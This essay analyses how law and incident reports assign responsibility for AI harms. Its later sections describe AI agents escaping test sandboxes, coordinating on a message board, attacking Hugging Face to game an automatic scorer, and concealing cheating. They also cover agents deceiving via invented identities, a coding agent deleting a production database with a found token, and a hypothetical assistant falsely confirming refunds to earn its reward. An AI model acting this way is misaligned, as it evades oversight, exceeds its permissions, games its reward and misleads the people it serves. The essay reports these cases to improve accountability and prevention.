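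The case is famous for the idea that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. That phrase comes from the tribunal, although the security expert Bruce Schneier and many others attribute it to the airline. Air Canada had argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He called it "a remarkable submission" and replied that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

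The airline's real argument was stranger than the famous one, because it would also have excused the airline from responsibility for its human staff. In law, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf, and what the agent does in that role normally counts as an act of the person or company they represent. Calling a chatbot an agent in this sense makes the company more responsible for it. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat AI systems as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise, he says, companies would have a reason to replace their staff with AI, since they would be liable for a person's mistakes but not for a machine's.

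Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Rivers also had to decide whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate. He found, on very little evidence, that it had not. The airline could not say why customers should check one part of its website against another. It also told him nothing about how the chatbot worked, so the ruling does not explain why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. An employee had told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem to update the chatbot, but Rivers ordered the airline only to pay Moffatt.

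Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a legal commentary, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. Other courts do not have to follow a small-claims tribunal, and a better-prepared company might do better than Air Canada, which relied partly on its contract terms but never produced them.

### Google's summaries

In January 2026, a Munich publishing house and one of its subsidiaries found that Google was linking them to scams. When someone typed the publisher's name into the search box, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". An AI-written summary above the results for that search began with "Yes", described the business as known for dubious practices, and advised readers what to do. The AI had confused the publishers with other companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention them.

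On 28 May, a Munich court ordered Google to stop making most of these claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The judgment, LG München I (2026), is an interim injunction and awards no damages. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was set to appeal.

PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the court attributed the false claims in the summaries to Google because only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. Google had argued that it was only displaying other people's information and that users could check the links. The court disagreed because the summaries were newly worded and made claims that appeared in none of the sources. Treating them like search results would also have left nobody responsible and the publishers without a legal remedy, since the owners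 of the linked websites had not made the false claims.

The judges freely described the AI as an agent, writing of statements that it had made itself and of its independent treatment of the search results. This wording counted against Google, although critics expect such wording to relieve a company of responsibility. The more the AI had added, the harder it was for Google to present the summary as somebody else's content, so its best defence was that the AI had done very little.

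When Google appealed to freedom of expression, the judges described the summary more mechanically. They gave this freedom less weight because an algorithm had produced the summary, and it was not a conviction that a person had formed. This is compatible with their earlier description, since a company can be responsible for a statement that nobody there believes. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" but considers the court's theory of liability far from ordinary.

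The publishers also did not have to prove that Google had been careless. Under German law, a court normally has to find fault to award damages, but not to order whoever causes this kind of harm to stop. The court was therefore enforcing something close to preventive responsibility, without assigning blame.

Google said it did not need to promise anything, because machine learning had since changed the text. Newer summaries even included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. The court accepted that the false claims had disappeared for the time being, but the summaries varied from search to search, and Google could not rule out that the claims would return. Google had also not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if they did. A developer that announces that its model "has learned to be honest" is in much the same position, because the announcement does not commit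 it to paying anything if the model makes false claims again.

### The defence that California abolished

In civil cases, California's AB 316 bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from claiming as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously (*Civil Code section 1714.46*). Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) calls the law, which she wrote, "a simple but powerful guardrail". The law firm Baker Botts notes that it took effect on 1 January 2026 and calls it "narrow but targeted", which seems more accurate.

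The law is compatible with AI systems acting autonomously, and its definition of AI mentions that they vary in autonomy. A developer can tell the public, in a press release for example, that its model acted alone, but it cannot use that claim as a defense in court.

Defendants can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments in September 2025 clarified this part of the bill. The analysis also cites the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. AB 316 doesn't change that rule, so anyone suing a developer for negligence must still show that the developer was careless.

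In the refund case, the developer could not defend itself in a Californian court by arguing that its assistant sent the false confirmations autonomously. But it could argue that no competent team would have expected the reward for closed tickets to produce them. This is Matthias's argument about learning machines in a form that AB 316 permits. Expert testimony that the model had learned something nobody could predict could support either defence. Judges will have to decide when such testimony is evidence about foreseeability and when it is being used to make the banned defence.

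The developer could also blame the shop for letting the assistant answer customers unsupervised, or the customers for not checking their bank statements. It presumably could not ask the jury to assign a share of the blame to the model, which is neither a person nor a legal entity. This prevents the jury from assigning part of the damages to a machine that cannot pay them. But many of the mock jurors who could no longer blame an AI moved its share to the user or the victim, and AB 316 does not stop real jurors from doing the same.

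### A deceptive model and a developer that must report it

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, describes models as agents more than most company notices do. It requires developers of these models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. These include a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The law also defines catastrophic risk partly by what a model might do without human oversight, including conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it.

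The first definition covers a model that deceives its developer. The developer must still report the incident, and a large developer that fails to do so faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The model's dishonesty doesn't excuse the developer under this law, since it creates the duty to report.

The agentive wording is also practical, because "deceptive techniques" covers a kind of behaviour whatever its mechanism. A developer therefore has to report the behaviour even if nobody yet knows what went wrong inside the model. Legislators could not have listed every technical fault that might lead a model to evade monitoring, and any list would soon have been out of date.

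However, the definition excludes deception that the developer deliberately provoked in a test, and the incident must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The refund assistant deceived customers about small sums, so its developer would not have to report it. A report must explain what happened and why it qualifies as a critical safety incident, but not which of the developer's decisions led to it, so a developer could satisfy SB 53 with an account that mentions only the model's deception.

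### Europe's rules on products that learn

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive answers Matthias's argument more directly. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless.

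Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning after the sale affects its safety. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm from that behaviour. Matthias thought that a lift or robot dog that learned after the sale was no longer under its maker's control. Under the directive, the maker has to pay partly because it chose to sell a product that would keep learning.

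Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software or an update within their control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A developer that runs a model on its own servers usually controls both the software and its updates, so it can become liable by retraining the model badly or by not retraining it when it should have. A company that substantially modifies a model outside the original developer's control and then sells it counts as the manufacturer of the modified version.

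The directive also limits two ways that manufacturers can still deflect responsibility in California. A manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party, such as a user with a malicious prompt, contributed to the harm. And a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. Under such a rule, Air Canada could have had to pay much more for not explaining how its chatbot worked.

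But the directive would not help the customers in the refund case, because missing refunds are a purely financial loss. It covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. The customers would have to rely on contract law and other national rules. The European Commission proposed a companion directive to make it easier to sue over carelessness with AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

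Bad advice is harder to classify. An Austrian newspaper's health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the fault lay in the information and not in the paper. The revised directive's preamble likewise says that information is not a product. A developer whose chatbot recommends a dangerous home cure may argue that it, too, has only published bad information. The claimant would answer that the software is the product and is defective because it generates such advice.

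Developers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect using the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was in their control, although member states may abolish this defence. The standard is demanding because it depends on what anyone could have found rather than on what the developer noticed. A developer could not rely on it if a simple comparison of messages and payment records would have exposed the fault.

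Each member state has until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into its own law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill to do so in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, its old rules largely continue to apply between private parties, because a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a company.

### What a company risks by explaining its fix

These laws and rulings mostly concern the harm itself, but Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence covers what a company does afterward. In American federal courts, if a company makes a change after a harm that would have made the harm less likely, the victim cannot use the change to prove that the company was negligent or that its product was defective. The official notes to the rule give two reasons: careful companies also improve their products after accidents, so a fix is not an admission of fault, and the law should not discourage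 anyone from making a product safer.

The rule has exceptions. If a company denies that it had control, or that a precaution was feasible, the victim may use the fix to prove otherwise. So if a developer told a court it had no control over its assistant's learned behaviour, the victim might be able to tell the jury that the developer had since retrained the assistant.

The timing of the fix also matters. Suppose the developer changes the reward in March, and the assistant invents a delivery date in May. The rule does not stop a customer misled in May from using the March fix, for instance as evidence that the developer knew the assistant might mislead people.

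Rule 407 protects the fix more clearly than it protects the notice about the fix. Many federal courts admit a company's own investigation of an accident as evidence, reasoning that finding out what went wrong is not itself a safety measure, but other courts disagree. The table applies the rule to sentences from notices about the missing refunds.

| Sentence in the notice | How customers could use it in a suit over the missing refunds |
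|---|---|
| "We have retrained the model." | Not to prove fault or a defect, but possibly to prove control if the developer denies it |
| "We rewarded our assistant for closed tickets without checking whether the refunds went out." | Possibly to prove fault, if the court sees it as an account of the cause and not as part of the fix |
| "Our assistant was dishonest with some customers about their refunds." | Possibly to prove what the assistant did, but not what the developer did wrong |

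The second sentence gives the public the most information and is the most dangerous for the developer. Admitting that a model has a bad character can hurt a company after the next incident, as it can hurt a dog's owner, but it does less damage in a lawsuit over the first one. A lawyer worried only about pending claims could reasonably prefer the third sentence, or no notice at all. So the law that prevents a company from blaming its model in court may give it a reason to blame the model in its announcements. There is no evidence that companies choose their words for this reason, and OpenAI openly said that launching the flattering ChatGPT was the wrong call.

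California has its own version of the rule, which does not mention product defects. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that this version does not apply to strict liability claims. The judges thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would leave a product dangerous, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence of an improvement out of one trial. That reasoning fits AI developers well, since millions of people may be using the same model.

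### Lawsuits instead of rules

After OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face, American politicians argued in the autumn of 2026 over whether existing liability law was enough. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks preferred existing law to new regulation. Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

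Lawsuits can start only after somebody has noticed the harm. In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal agents had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, which the police system flagged as spam, and had tried to fill in visa applications. Kahn (2026) writes in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that Anthropic told the governments involved months after the events, apparently because it had only just found the incidents in its logs. The White House then told AI companies to report such incidents and help repair the damage, which was the closest it had come to setting a rule for them.

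Laws that require intent, such as the main American hacking law, also leave a gap. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan reports that the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that neither civil nor criminal hacking law is well equipped for autonomous agents. Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that an agent might do something criminal by human standards without anyone being held responsible. Describing the model differently does not close the gap, because nobody can prosecute it if it is an agent, and nobody used it intending to break in if it is a tool. Victims might still sue for negligence, but they would have to prove that the developer had been careless.

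Two proposals in Congress would address this by making developers liable. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would hold developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Courts would have to decide what is reasonable, so developers could argue that they had done enough. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would remove that argument by making developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

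Kahn warns that strict liability of this kind might not work, could hold back open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. Even a very rich company could not pay for a large enough disaster, so the threat of liability would deter it less than the size of the harm warrants. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot supervise what strangers do with them, so it might stop publishing them if it had to pay for all the consequences. And a developer that had to pay for the mistakes of every shop using its model might decide to run the shops' customer service itself.

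### Ferguson's tool

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, objects to describing AI tools as if they were people. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that Ferguson promised at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" for as long as he is chairman. Ferguson argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that when companies had claimed a system escaped human control, audit trails later showed that it had followed its instructions. Within days, news reports confirmed that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

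Ferguson's argument works for systems that do what people tell them to. It fits the refund assistant badly, because nobody told it to send false confirmations. Its developer is responsible for rewarding closed tickets without checking the payments, and seeing this requires some explanation of how training shapes behaviour. Saying that the assistant only did what it was told would obscure the developer's decision almost as much as calling the assistant dishonest.

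Calling AI a tool can also protect its maker. In September 2024, Ferguson dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake customer reviews. He argued that a provider is not liable just because others could use its product to deceive. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. Ferguson's dissent is consistent with his later remarks, since responsibility for a tool usually falls on the person who directs it. X relied on the same idea when it blamed Grok's users for the images Grok had made.

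In the same dissent, Ferguson supported a case against DoNotPay, a company that had deceived consumers about what its AI could do. A developer might run a similar risk if it announced that its model "has learned to be honest" after fixing only the behaviour in one test. Customers might rely on this claim about the product, and the developer would have no good evidence for it. This may be the most direct legal danger of describing a fix as reform, although falsely promising a complete repair would be just as misleading. Brinsa cautions that Ferguson's views are not law.

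An accident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility even when everyone agrees that the AI was a tool. In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hit a problem with a password or similar credential while working for PocketOS. It found an access token for the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file. Although PocketOS had given it explicit safety rules, the agent used the token to delete the storage volume that held the live database, which also deleted the backups. The whole incident took about nine seconds. The agent then wrote a confession listing the principles it had violated.

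A court would be more interested in four companies than in the agent, which many headlines said had gone rogue. Anthropic trained the model, Cursor built the agent around it, PocketOS left the token where the agent could find it, and the cloud provider let the agent delete the volume without a second confirmation. Each company could blame the other three without claiming that the AI had acted autonomously, and AB 316 would allow that.

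## Which account of an incident helps prevent the next one

A court would have to decide which of the four companies should pay for the PocketOS deletion. Someone who only wants to prevent the next deletion can ask all four to change something, because a more cautious model, a stricter coding agent, a better-hidden token or a second confirmation might each have prevented this one. Step 4 of the worry about reform descriptions is that a developer under less pressure does less to prevent incidents. But a description could also hinder prevention without reducing pressure, by leading investigators to look at the wrong part of the system. There is little direct evidence about pressure and a good deal more about where investigators look.

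### Why safety researchers distrust "human error"

During the Second World War, American pilots who had just landed B-17 bombers kept retracting the wheels when they meant to raise the flaps. The air force blamed pilot error. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the two switches were side by side and felt the same, so he suggested attaching a small wheel to one and a wedge to the other. These accidents practically stopped. Dismissing the pilots would have left later crews with the same switches.

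Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has flown airliners, calls the air force's way of thinking the bad apple theory. On this theory, the system is basically safe and accidents come from a few unreliable people, so an investigation ends once it has found them. In *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, Dekker argues that an investigation should start there. People mostly do what makes sense to them, given what they know and want at the time. The investigator therefore has to find out why the mistake looked like the right thing to do, which is hard for anyone who already knows the outcome.

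Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she describes a system as a series of levels, such as operators, managers, the company and its regulator. Each level sets limits for the one below and needs a way to check whether they hold. After an accident, the investigator goes up through the levels and asks which limits were missing and why the people there thought they were doing enough.

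Leveson and Clark Turner had earlier investigated the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses. After an overdose in Ontario in 1985, the manufacturer could not reproduce the fault. It suspected a switch, changed the design and claimed the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. Software faults then caused more overdoses, including two in Texas. After those two, the manufacturer told hospitals to disable a key on the keyboard, but a different software fault caused another overdose in Washington State. Earlier models had hardware locks that stopped such doses whatever the software did, but the manufacturer had left these out of the Therac-25.

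The manufacturer stopped investigating too early, even though it had described and removed a technical defect rather than blaming an operator or a wicked machine.

Saying "the model misbehaved" can end an inquiry, just as saying "the pilot made an error" can, because both identify whatever was closest to the harm. But it is easier to go on to ask why a model misbehaved than why a bad employee did, because the question leads directly to how the developer trained the model. Investigators can also rerun the model thousands of times and can often read the reasoning it wrote before it acted.

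Dekker's method requires some agentive wording, because to find out why an action made sense to a pilot, an investigator has to describe what the pilot believed and was trying to do. Investigators of AI incidents describe models in much the same way, and they would lose information if they didn't.

### What followed 1,060 incidents

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examines the aftermath of 1,060 incidents from a public repository, using a language model to classify most of them. It found some acknowledgement (such as a company statement or a public outcry) in 54% of cases and attribution (an investigation or a lawsuit) in 47%. Only 15% led to a remedy (punishment or compensation), and 28% led to reform.

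In this study, "reform" means changes to the design of an AI system, the end of a product or feature, and new laws or company policies. It does not refer to a model's character. The paper's table also lists content removals and product recalls under reform, but its text discusses them under remedy. Design changes followed 112 incidents, changes in law or policy 79, and discontinuations 47. Even if no incident had more than one of these, they would add up to only 238 incidents, or 22%. The figure of 28% is possible only if the 121 removals count as reform too, so it may include companies that only took down an offensive image.

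Design changes come closest to preventing a repeat, but they followed fewer than 11% of incidents. Companies were more than four times as likely to issue a statement as to change a design.

Some of this is probably talk in place of prevention, but the repository relies mostly on news reports, and journalists hear about a company's statement much more often than about its new training data. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed changes companies made privately. They also did not record how the statements described the AI, so the study cannot show whether companies that call their models wrongdoers fix less. Researchers could test step 4 by sorting the same statements into reform and repair descriptions and checking how often the failures came back in each group.

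### Three test failures in the summer of 2026

In July and August 2026, three organisations reported that models had acted against outsiders during testing. Their reports are unusually detailed, and two come from developers who can retrain the models.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents (copies of a model that work through tasks by themselves) running in sandboxes that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. From May, some left notes for other agents on an internal server that supplied software, and later used the server to get online. In July, during tests of hacking ability, they broke into Hugging Face. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used this message board and 700 joined the attack, most often to learn how the test's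 automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the test environment.

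The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. They include an attempt to get malicious code into a software project using invented identities. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, partly because a volunteer maintainer rejected the code.

The table separates causes in the models' tendencies from causes in the way people had set up and supervised the tests.

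| Organisation | Cause | What it changed or promised |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: model | Training had rewarded some cheating, and the models rarely gave up, contacted other agents without permission and adopted their goals | Rewards for stopping safely or reporting a broken task, and training to distrust unauthorised instructions |
| OpenAI: set-up | The server offered a way out, monitors did not cover these tests, and staff did not act on early warnings | Tighter isolation, monitoring of the models' written reasoning, and clearer rules on who can stop a run |
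| Anthropic: model | One model carried on after recognising a real target, and another argued itself out of a correct suspicion | More training on how far a model should go to complete a task |
| Anthropic: set-up | The internet connection was open, the prompt set no limits on where to search, and nobody watched the tests live | Continuous monitoring and stricter checks on contractors |
| AISI: model | The agents were persistent, and deception emerged as a way to finish the task | Further analysis with Anthropic and OpenAI, since AISI cannot retrain their models |
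| AISI: set-up | Internet access was broad, some tasks contained mistakes, and monitoring was not designed for the tests | Narrower internet access, live monitoring, and checks that each task has a proper solution |

The most useful part of OpenAI's account describes a fix that failed. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to a test in which agents were using the server as a message board, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. A week later, the agents overloaded and crashed the server. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weakness the agents had used, rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another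 weakness, got back online and set up a new message board.

The responders had repaired the server as though it were the problem, which is what a narrow description of a repair leads to. "A vulnerability gave our test programs too much access, and we have closed it" would have been true on 6 July. Describing the agents in more human terms, such as "the agents look for a way out when they are stuck, and they help one another", would have given the responders reason to think that closing one hole was not enough. Some staff had seen the message board in May and others in June, but OpenAI says that the leaders of the July response did not know about it or understand its significance, so in Leveson's terms the information never reached the level that could have used it.

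A description of the models' tendencies alone would have left out just as much. OpenAI estimates that if its current monitoring had been running, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that, in a test, giving the models the instructions and surrounding software of its public products could make them over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

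The tendencies themselves resulted from decisions about training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. The hacking test then gave models an occasion to act on these tendencies. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The developer had trained models that seldom give up, and then gave them tasks that may have had no solution. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* concludes more broadly that reinforcement learning "naturally creates temptations for models to misbehave".

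Anthropic puts more weight on the set-up, and considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", a harness being the software around a model. This is fair for most of what happened, since the models had been told to attack something and given false information about where they were. But Claude Opus 4.7 identified the target as real in all four of its runs and never stopped. A newer research model did stop, though Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. Closing the internet connection would not have shown how Opus 4.7 behaves when it learns that it is attacking a real company.

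Anthropic's classification is also the opposite of what critics of reform descriptions expect. A company that sells a model partly on its good character has a reason to prefer the explanation that the equipment failed.

Anthropic says that, in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture", it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Software companies use blameless postmortems to find out what went wrong without punishing the staff involved, who might otherwise hide their mistakes. A company can still say which decision was wrong. Models do not need the same protection, although OpenAI's agents tried to conceal their cheating. Greenblatt found that this concealment was mostly aimed at the automatic scorer and rarely seemed intended to deceive people.

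The summer's incidents fit poorly with step 4. All three reports are full of agentive wording, and OpenAI quotes agents calling themselves a "swarm". Yet the company also delayed its largest planned training run, at what it calls significant cost. So a company can use agentive wording and still take prevention seriously. But OpenAI was under enormous pressure, because another company had publicly reported an attack before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. The wording of a notice may matter more after a small incident that few people are following, such as the missing refunds.

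### The dispute over "going rogue"

Many headlines about these incidents said that AI had gone rogue. Ahmed quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who objected that such language makes an already hard problem of control harder. In the Anthropic case, Seth said, the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Ahmed also quotes Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California, on "accountability laundering", by which she means that the designer, the deployer, the business customer and the user can each say that nobody knows yet who is responsible.

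The Associated Press (AP), whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, says journalists should avoid giving AI systems human characteristics and should remember that people with their own aims build them (Meir, *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, 2023). Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* quotes a later AP warning, from September 2026, that these systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". AP wants reporters to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect.

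In that column, Anika Collier Navaroli compares the Hugging Face attack to a child in her family who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi. The child had learned on an earlier holiday that the password was a surname and a room number. Nobody would say that the child had escaped containment, and Navaroli thinks the phrase is equally absurd for a model. The comparison helps counter melodrama, but it does not make the model's behaviour less important. A parent would want to know that the child tries passwords, especially if the next one protects a bank account. Navaroli's explanation that the child had "a ton of motivation" is also the kind of language that AP tells reporters not to use about a machine.

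Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that AI companies are responsible for their models and do not fully control them, and that the Hugging Face attack showed both. Its author, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, once saw some value in resisting human-like descriptions, because they risk absolving the people who build the systems. But when he posted about agents leaving notes for one another, readers replied that a model has no intentions, so there was nothing to worry about. He came to see arguments over terms as invitations to stop thinking about the danger.

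Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* argues that better test environments are necessary, but that models also have internet access outside tests. The models that AISI tested had been trained to be honest, and some still deceived people. A purely mechanical account can leave these facts out, and a reader who learns only that a test was badly configured will expect fixing the configuration to end the danger.

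Seth's remark is roughly right about the instructions Anthropic gave. It doesn't cover what Opus 4.7 did after it recognised a real target, and it fits the AISI case less well, because nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. If "it did what people told it to do" means only that people gave it a goal, the same would be true of almost any employee who commits fraud to meet a sales target.

"Going rogue" has a different defect, which has little to do with anthropomorphism. It implies that an agent abandoned its task, when most of these agents pursued theirs much too hard. Anthropic saw no sign of a model following a goal of its own, and AISI concluded that its agents were trying to complete the task. There were partial exceptions at OpenAI, where some agents lost sight of their own tasks and worked for the group, while others refused to take part. An engineer who expects a rebellion will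 look for a hidden goal, when it is more urgent to find out what the training rewarded and whether the model had any acceptable way to give up.

AP's position is less strict than its warning suggests. *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) describes a new entry on the term "AI agent", which covers systems designed to act autonomously for a person or institution. The entry advises writers to explain what the agent is for. A journalist could follow that advice and still write that OpenAI's models had learned in training to get around restrictions, and that OpenAI then tested them without the monitors it used elsewhere. That sentence describes actions by both the models and the company.

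### Three fixes for the refund assistant, followed into the next model

Much of the disagreement is about the incident that just happened. Preventing another also depends on how a fix affects the developer's next model, which may replace the current one within months. The figures below are invented.

The shop's assistant talks to 10,000 customers a month. It wrongly tells 400 of them that their refund is on its way and gives another 200 a made-up delivery date for a missing parcel. Both kinds of message earn the reward for closed tickets. The developer could respond in three ways.

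A filter could compare each refund message with the payment records. Suppose it stops 95% of the false ones. Then 20 get through, and the filter doesn't catch any of the 200 false delivery dates, so 220 customers are misled. The developer trains the next model with the same reward, and this model is better at earning it. It produces 600 false refund messages and 400 false delivery dates. The filter still works and lets through only 30 of the false refund messages, but 430 customers are now misled.

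The developer could instead retrain the assistant on examples of honest answers while keeping the old reward for future models. The retraining partly carries over to delivery dates, as such training sometimes does, and the assistant misleads only 140 customers a month, which is better than the filter's result. But the developer builds the next model from scratch with the old reward, and nobody thinks to repeat the retraining. That model misleads 1,000 customers a month.

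The third option is to change the reward, so that a ticket counts as closed only if everything the assistant told the customer matches the shop's records. The developer retrains the current model with this reward, which brings the number down to 80. It also adds a release test of 2,000 simulated conversations, many of them unlike the training, and will not release a model that misleads the customer in more than 1% of them. The first version of the next model misleads customers in a new way, by promising that a member of staff will call, which the records can neither confirm nor contradict. The test catches this in 60 conversations, three times the limit. The developer changes the scoring to check promised calls too, then trains the model again, which reduces the misleading test conversations to 10. In the shop, that rate would mean about 50 misled customers a month.

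| Fix | Misled before the fix | Misled after the fix | Misled by the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for refund messages | 600 | 220 | 430 |
| Retraining, with the old reward kept for later models | 600 | 140 | 1,000 |
| New reward and release test | 600 | 80 | 50 |

Different numbers would give a different ranking, but the example shows why retraining can do better than a filter at first and worse once the next model arrives. A filter stays in place but checks only for problems somebody anticipated. Retraining changes one set of weights, and the next model may not start from those weights. A reward and a release test are part of how the developer makes models, so they apply to the next one unless somebody removes them. A developer would still be wise to combine the fixes, because a filter may take a day to install while a new reward takes weeks, and customers need protection in the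 meantime.

The release test helps most with prevention, because it found a trick that nobody had predicted when they changed the reward. But a model may behave better in a test than in a shop, and 2,000 conversations can miss a rare failure.

Each description of the incident also suggests a fix. "False refund confirmations" suggests a filter, "a dishonest assistant" suggests lessons in honesty, and "we rewarded closed tickets without checking" suggests changing the reward. But only someone who has noticed the model's wider tendency to say whatever keeps customers quiet has a reason to fill the release test with conversations about other subjects. The best fix in the example therefore required knowing both what the model tended to do and what the developer had rewarded.

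### A report with the decision in it

The two notices about the refunds each left something out. A better one would name the tendency, the decision that produced it, who made that decision and what now prevents a repeat. Continuing with the invented figures, the developer might write:

> In March and April, our assistant told 800 customers that refunds were on their way when the shop had not sent them, and gave another 400 customers made-up delivery dates. The assistant tends to say whatever will keep a customer from writing back. In our tests it did this on several subjects and under different instructions, but not in reports to the shop's managers, where there was no ticket to close. We trained it to do this by rewarding it for each ticket that stayed closed for two days, without comparing its messages with the shop's records. Our head of product chose this reward because it was quick to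 measure. Two engineers proposed checking the records, but our head of product postponed the check to meet the launch date. We now reward the assistant only when its messages match the records. We will not release this assistant, or any later model for the same job, if it misleads customers in more than 1% of 2,000 test conversations. The current version did so in 16, or 0.8%. Our head of safety can stop a release, and an outside auditor will publish the results of every test. All 800 customers now have their refunds, and we have written to the 400 who received false dates.

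The second paragraph would fit in a reform description and the fourth in a repair description. Neither excuses the company, because the third paragraph comes between them. The report also gives a rate that an auditor can check and does not claim that the assistant has become honest.

The last paragraph has no effect on future incidents, but it belongs in the account. Wong and Rieder argue in *When Algorithms Fail* (2025) that neither withdrawing a harmful system nor reversing its decisions fully deals with the harm already done. For example, a customer who missed a rent payment while waiting for her refund may need more than the refund.

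Naming the person who decided carries a risk that Dekker would recognise. Readers may conclude that the head of product was a bad apple, and the company may replace her with someone who faces the same launch date and makes the same choice. To reduce that risk, the report explains her decision and mentions the engineers' proposal. It also names an office with real authority, so that the blame doesn't fall on whichever junior employee typed in the reward.

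Brookings has proposed rules for wording that cover some of the same ground. They are meant for laws and public contracts:

- Writers should use operational verbs for AI systems, such as "classify", "score" and "rank".
- They should keep "decide" for people and institutions.
- They should name each party, so that "AI verifies identity" becomes a statement about which contractor uses which developer's software, trained on what data and with what thresholds.
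- They should replace claims about what a system understands with claims that somebody can test.

The refund report follows the last three. Only people decide anything in it, it says who they are, and it gives a threshold.

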